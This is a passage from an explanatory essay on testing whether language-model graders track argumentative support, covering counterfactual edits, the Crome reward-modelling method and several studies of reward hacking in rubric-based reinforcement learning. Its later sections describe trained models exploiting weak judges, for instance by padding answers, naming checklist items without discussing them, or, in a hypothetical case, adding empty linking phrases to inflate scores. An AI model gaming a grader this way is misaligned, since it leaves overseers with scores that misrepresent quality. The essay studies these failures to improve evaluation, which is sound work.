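The predictions for the two tasks match only in the last two rows. The results on small talk, stories, viewpoint and prompt layout therefore suggest what might disturb a grader, but they don't measure whether its score falls when an argument loses support. A model with firm opinions could do very well on all the tests of moral steadiness because it ignores the stated reasons, and ignoring them would also give it a strong belief bias as a grader.

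Even the warnings apply only partly to argument graders. A distraction that moved a support score from 8 to 7 might not change a choice among five verdicts, because verdicts are coarser. But a clear instruction to score only the stated premises might protect a grader from distractions that affect an adviser.

Giving the same models both tasks on the same edited texts would show how much carries over from one task to the other. Cooper and colleagues' dataset could supply the arguments. A centrality rating near 1 means raters judged that the position can't survive without the claim the critique attacks, so deleting that claim should lower the support score a lot. Deleting a claim whose critique was rated near 0 should barely change the support score. If the models with the steadiest moral verdicts also showed the biggest difference between these two deletions, tests on cases would be a fair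 substitute for tests on arguments.

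## Can a grader pass these tests and still be fooled?

Suppose a grader lowers its score when the angling argument loses P1 (hooked fish feel pain), does not change its score because of the sentence about fishing licences, and gives the reversed conclusion a low score. These tests cover only a few of the possible edits and arguments, while the claim that the grader tracks support covers all of them. Passing any number of tests therefore can't prove the claim, but one clear failure refutes it for that kind of edit, provided that controls rule out noise and charitable reading.

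Some invented figures show how far apart the two results are. Say that a grader that tracks support passes a given test 95% of the time, and that a grader relying on a shortcut passes 60% of the time, because shortcuts often give the right answer. If both kinds of grader are equally common, then

- P(tracks support | pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%
- P(tracks support | fail) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%

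If the tests all use the same kind of edit, passing more of them is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because a grader that passes one deletion test by using a shortcut will probably pass the next twenty the same way.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A grader might pass these tests by recognising signs that an argument has been edited. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. About half the originals and half the rewrites were positive, so a review's opinion didn't reveal whether it had been rewritten. BERT still told originals from rewrites 77.3% of the time, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies did so 69.2% of the time. A grader that detects such traces could mark down every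 damaged argument without following the reasoning. Neutral edits would expose this grader only if they left the same traces as the damaging edits.

Another grader might check that every part of an argument is present without evaluating what each part says. It looks for a fact about fish, a fact about anglers and a moral rule, and takes marks off if one is missing, so it passes every deletion test. But replacing P1 with "People often discuss whether hooked fish feel pain" would fool it. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could pass their test in a similar way, by giving one generic list for every case.

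Even a perfect grader of support won't penalize false premises, because it takes the premises as given. "Any pastime whose name begins with A is wrong, and angling is such a pastime, so angling is wrong" deserves full marks for support. This does no harm if people remember that the score measures only support. But a model rewarded for support alone could learn to invent premises that support its conclusion.

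### Edited pairs as training data

An obvious response to a grader that ignores damage to an argument is to train it on damaged arguments. Kaushik and colleagues tried this on film reviews and on a task closer to judging support, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. People rewrote one of the two sentences so that the right answer changed. The table shows how often BERT was right. Always giving the most common answer would score about 35%.

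| BERT's training data | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a rewritten premise |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly rewritten | 73.5% | 64.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% |

BERT did better on rewritten premises after training on a few thousand edited pairs than after training on hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. But the same pool of workers wrote the rewrites for both the training data and the test, so BERT may partly have learned the workers' habits.

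Joshi and He (2021) checked this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by sorting the edits by type. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time and tested it on edits of the same type and of other types.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
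| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

After training on insertions, the model scored four points higher on insertions but 14 points lower on negations. Anyone who tested it only on insertions would have thought it had improved.

Suppose every damaged argument in a training set lacks P1. P3 (anglers hook fish merely for amusement) then appears in both the good and the bad version of each pair, so it never helps the grader tell them apart. The grader learns to check for fish pain but may learn nothing about motives. Joshi and He proved, in a simplified linear model, that such incomplete edits can do more harm than no edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

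Accuracy on a different collection rose when Joshi and He added types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. Training on some broad types of edit also improved accuracy on other types. On a collection of yes-or-no questions, for example, training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on those with changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

#### Pairs that should tie

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on edits that should change the score and on pairs that should not. Their method, Crome, starts from questions with two answers each:

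1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to that question good, such as factual accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of those qualities, with as few other changes as possible. The label records which version is better.
3. Both answers from a pair go under an unrelated question, with the label "tie".
4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

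If the reward model scores two answers *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that the first is better with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). On the pairs from step 2, training pushes this probability towards 1 for the better answer. On ties the penalty is

−½ [log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + log σ(*r*₂ − *r*₁)],

which is smallest when the scores are equal.

For angling, step 2 might pair the full argument with a version that lacks P1. Step 3 would then give both versions the conclusion "Libraries should open on Sundays". Neither version supports that conclusion, so any remaining difference in score must come from something else, such as length. Xu and colleagues tested reward models in a similar way, by pairing solutions with the wrong question, and Crome uses this kind of mismatch in training.

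RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B picked the better one 87.8% of the time when trained with Crome, compared with 82.5% with a rival method and 81.2% with ordinary training. reWordBench alters the same material in ways Crome had not trained on, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the others on 21 of 23 such changes. Versions trained without the neutral pairs, which are labelled as ties, did worse.

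Crome is only a partial fix, though. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for its rival. Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of several answers to a prompt, then had GPT-4 compare the picks. GPT-4 chose Crome's pick about twice as often as the ordinary reward model's, whether there were 4 candidates or 32. This puts only mild pressure on Crome, because the model writing the candidates was not trained on Crome's scores.

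### When the writer learns from the score

In *reinforcement learning*, a language model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Over thousands of rounds, the model can pick up any habit the grader rewards, including ones nobody thought to test.

This is clearest in mathematics, where answers can be checked. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model trained on school word problems with a judge that saw no answer key. The judge accepted more and more of the model's solutions, while the model's accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

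For open-ended questions, the judge usually checks the answer against a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the rubric items that the judge had newly credited. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

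| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. Of the credits they gave wrongly, a third went to answers that contained only some of the required elements, and a fifth went to answers that were merely on the right topic. The judges also credited claims that they had inferred but the answer never made (18%) and claims that lacked a required reason or qualification (17%). A grader of arguments with these habits would fill in missing premises too generously and accept replacement premises that were merely on topic.

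Using the strong judge didn't solve the problem, because the checklist was incomplete. In the medical run with that judge, the three checking models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and all the evaluators were language models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

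#### Edits that predicted the damage

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to combining a perturbation test with such training. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the usual reward, a weighted sum of checklist items. The model's coverage of the checklists in a separate medical benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria, which were never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

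Edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 cases had already shown why. The table compares the usual reward with a repaired one. The repaired reward groups related items, credits a group only if all its items hold, and withholds that credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

| Edit | Change in usual reward | Change in repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.0 |
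| Name a medical item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

With the usual reward, deleting the most important advice lowered the score no more than a paraphrase raised it, and inserting a medical term more than made up for the deletion. Summing the items treats them all as convergent, in the terms used for arguments, but some are linked. For example, advice to drink fluids can't make up for failing to send someone to hospital.

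The repaired reward responded better to all three substantive edits, but the model trained on it still fell from 54.1 to 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Its answers were three times as long as the untrained model's and full of correct but unrequested material, which still earned reward and which none of the four edits tested. The repaired reward did not fully pass the tests, because it changed little when advice was missing, but it shows that a score can improve on one set of edits and still be exploited through a change outside that set.

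Training against a judge doesn't always end this way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before scoring also scored higher with a stronger judge, while models trained with non-reasoning judges severely exploited the judges they were trained with. Most of the improvement came in a late jump, after 700 to 1,000 steps. By then, the models could have learned to write better, or learned to produce something else that both judges score highly.

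For moral arguments, the nearest case is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). It trained a model to argue about moral questions, with the model itself as judge, using the same 15 dimensions of argument quality as Mirzakhmedova and colleagues. A separate, larger judge agreed with the model on whether quality rose or fell, but not on how high it was. This is again agreement between raters, and two language models may well both give high scores to the same empty phrases.

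None of these studies repeated its edits while the writer was being trained. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made its edits before training and then tracked only the quality of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues regraded new answers throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did too, comparing the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps. Regrading can show that the gap between two judges is growing, but identifying which feature of the text is responsible requires edits.

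### A writer that links everything

Suppose a model is trained to write moral arguments using scores from a grader of support, and it learns to add the same phrase to every premise, as in "Hooked fish feel pain, which helps to show that recreational angling is wrong." The grader might reward this, since older essay-scoring programs gave too much credit for "on the other hand".

The phrase adds no support, because it only asserts that the conclusion follows from the premise. A grader scoring overall quality might reasonably give some credit for clarity.

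In an example with invented scores, two graders both give the linked argument an 8. The first gives any argument 4 marks and adds one for each phrase. The second judges support correctly, giving the angling argument a 6, and then adds half a mark for each phrase.

| Edit to the linked argument | Score should | Counts phrases | Tracks support but rewards phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | 8 |
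| Delete P1 and its phrase | Fall | 7 | 3.5 |
| Replace P1 with the licence sentence, keep the phrase | Fall | 8 | 4 |
| Weaken P1 to "may feel pain", keep the phrase | Fall | 8 | 6 |
| Reverse the conclusion and change the phrases to match | Fall to near the bottom | 8 | 3 |
| Add the licence sentence without a phrase | Stay the same | 8 | 8 |
| Add the licence sentence with a phrase | Stay the same | 9 | 8.5 |
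| Remove all four phrases, keep the premises | Stay the same | 4 | 6 |

Simply deleting a premise exposes neither grader, because the phrase disappears along with the premise. Adding a plain irrelevant sentence doesn't expose them either. Swapping or weakening a premise while keeping its phrase exposes the first grader, and so does the reversal.

The second grader reacts correctly to every edit that damages a premise. Only the last two edits reveal its habit of rewarding phrases, because they change the number of phrases without changing support. The original angling argument has no such phrases, so the only edit in this table that would reveal the habit there is adding the licence sentence with a phrase, which would raise the score from 6 to 6.5. An experimenter who added only the plain licence sentence before training would miss the habit. Once the writer discovers it, 12 linked but irrelevant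 sentences could raise the score of an argument that deserves a 2 to an 8.

### Unseen edits, human editors and repeated tests

**Unseen types of edit.** Joshi and He's results are a strong reason to keep some types of edit out of training. A grader trained on deletions should be tested with on-topic swaps and weakened premises, and reWordBench provided such unseen edits for Crome. This protection weakens if a developer keeps choosing whichever grader does best on the hidden edits, because that is in effect training on them. Someone also has to think of the right edits, and some, such as removing connecting phrases, become obvious only after a writer has started to overuse those phrases.

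**Edits written by people.** Using human editors avoids having a model grade damage written in its own style, and it helps that different people make different edits. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%. But Joshi and He found that editors often created contradictions by adding words like "not", and models trained on these edits relied on such words even more than before. On sentences where a negation did not signal a contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. BERT was also able to spot human rewrites, another sign that people's edits follow patterns. Several editors, each writing both critical and neutral edits, would be safer than one, though this is slow at about five minutes per review.

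**Repeated testing as the writer changes.** This is the only one of the three that examines the arguments the grader will face. An experimenter could stop training at intervals, collect the writer's latest arguments and look for anything that has become more common since the last check. If connecting phrases have become twice as common, the experimenter should next remove them from good arguments and add them to irrelevant sentences. The intervals have to be short because quality can fall quickly. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its training with regular checks, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, and ended at 23.8.

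Scoring the parts separately also helps, because a single number can hide declines in some of them. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some components of a rubric score fall systematically while the total rises.

Nobody has shown that repeated edit tests would catch a model's new trick in time, but *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a way to find out. It gives a judge a known bias so that researchers can see when a model begins to exploit it. An experimenter could instruct a grader to reward connecting phrases, train a model against it, and have a second team that doesn't know about the instruction run the edit tests. If that team can't find the planted bias, then passing its tests is only weak evidence that another grader is unbiased.
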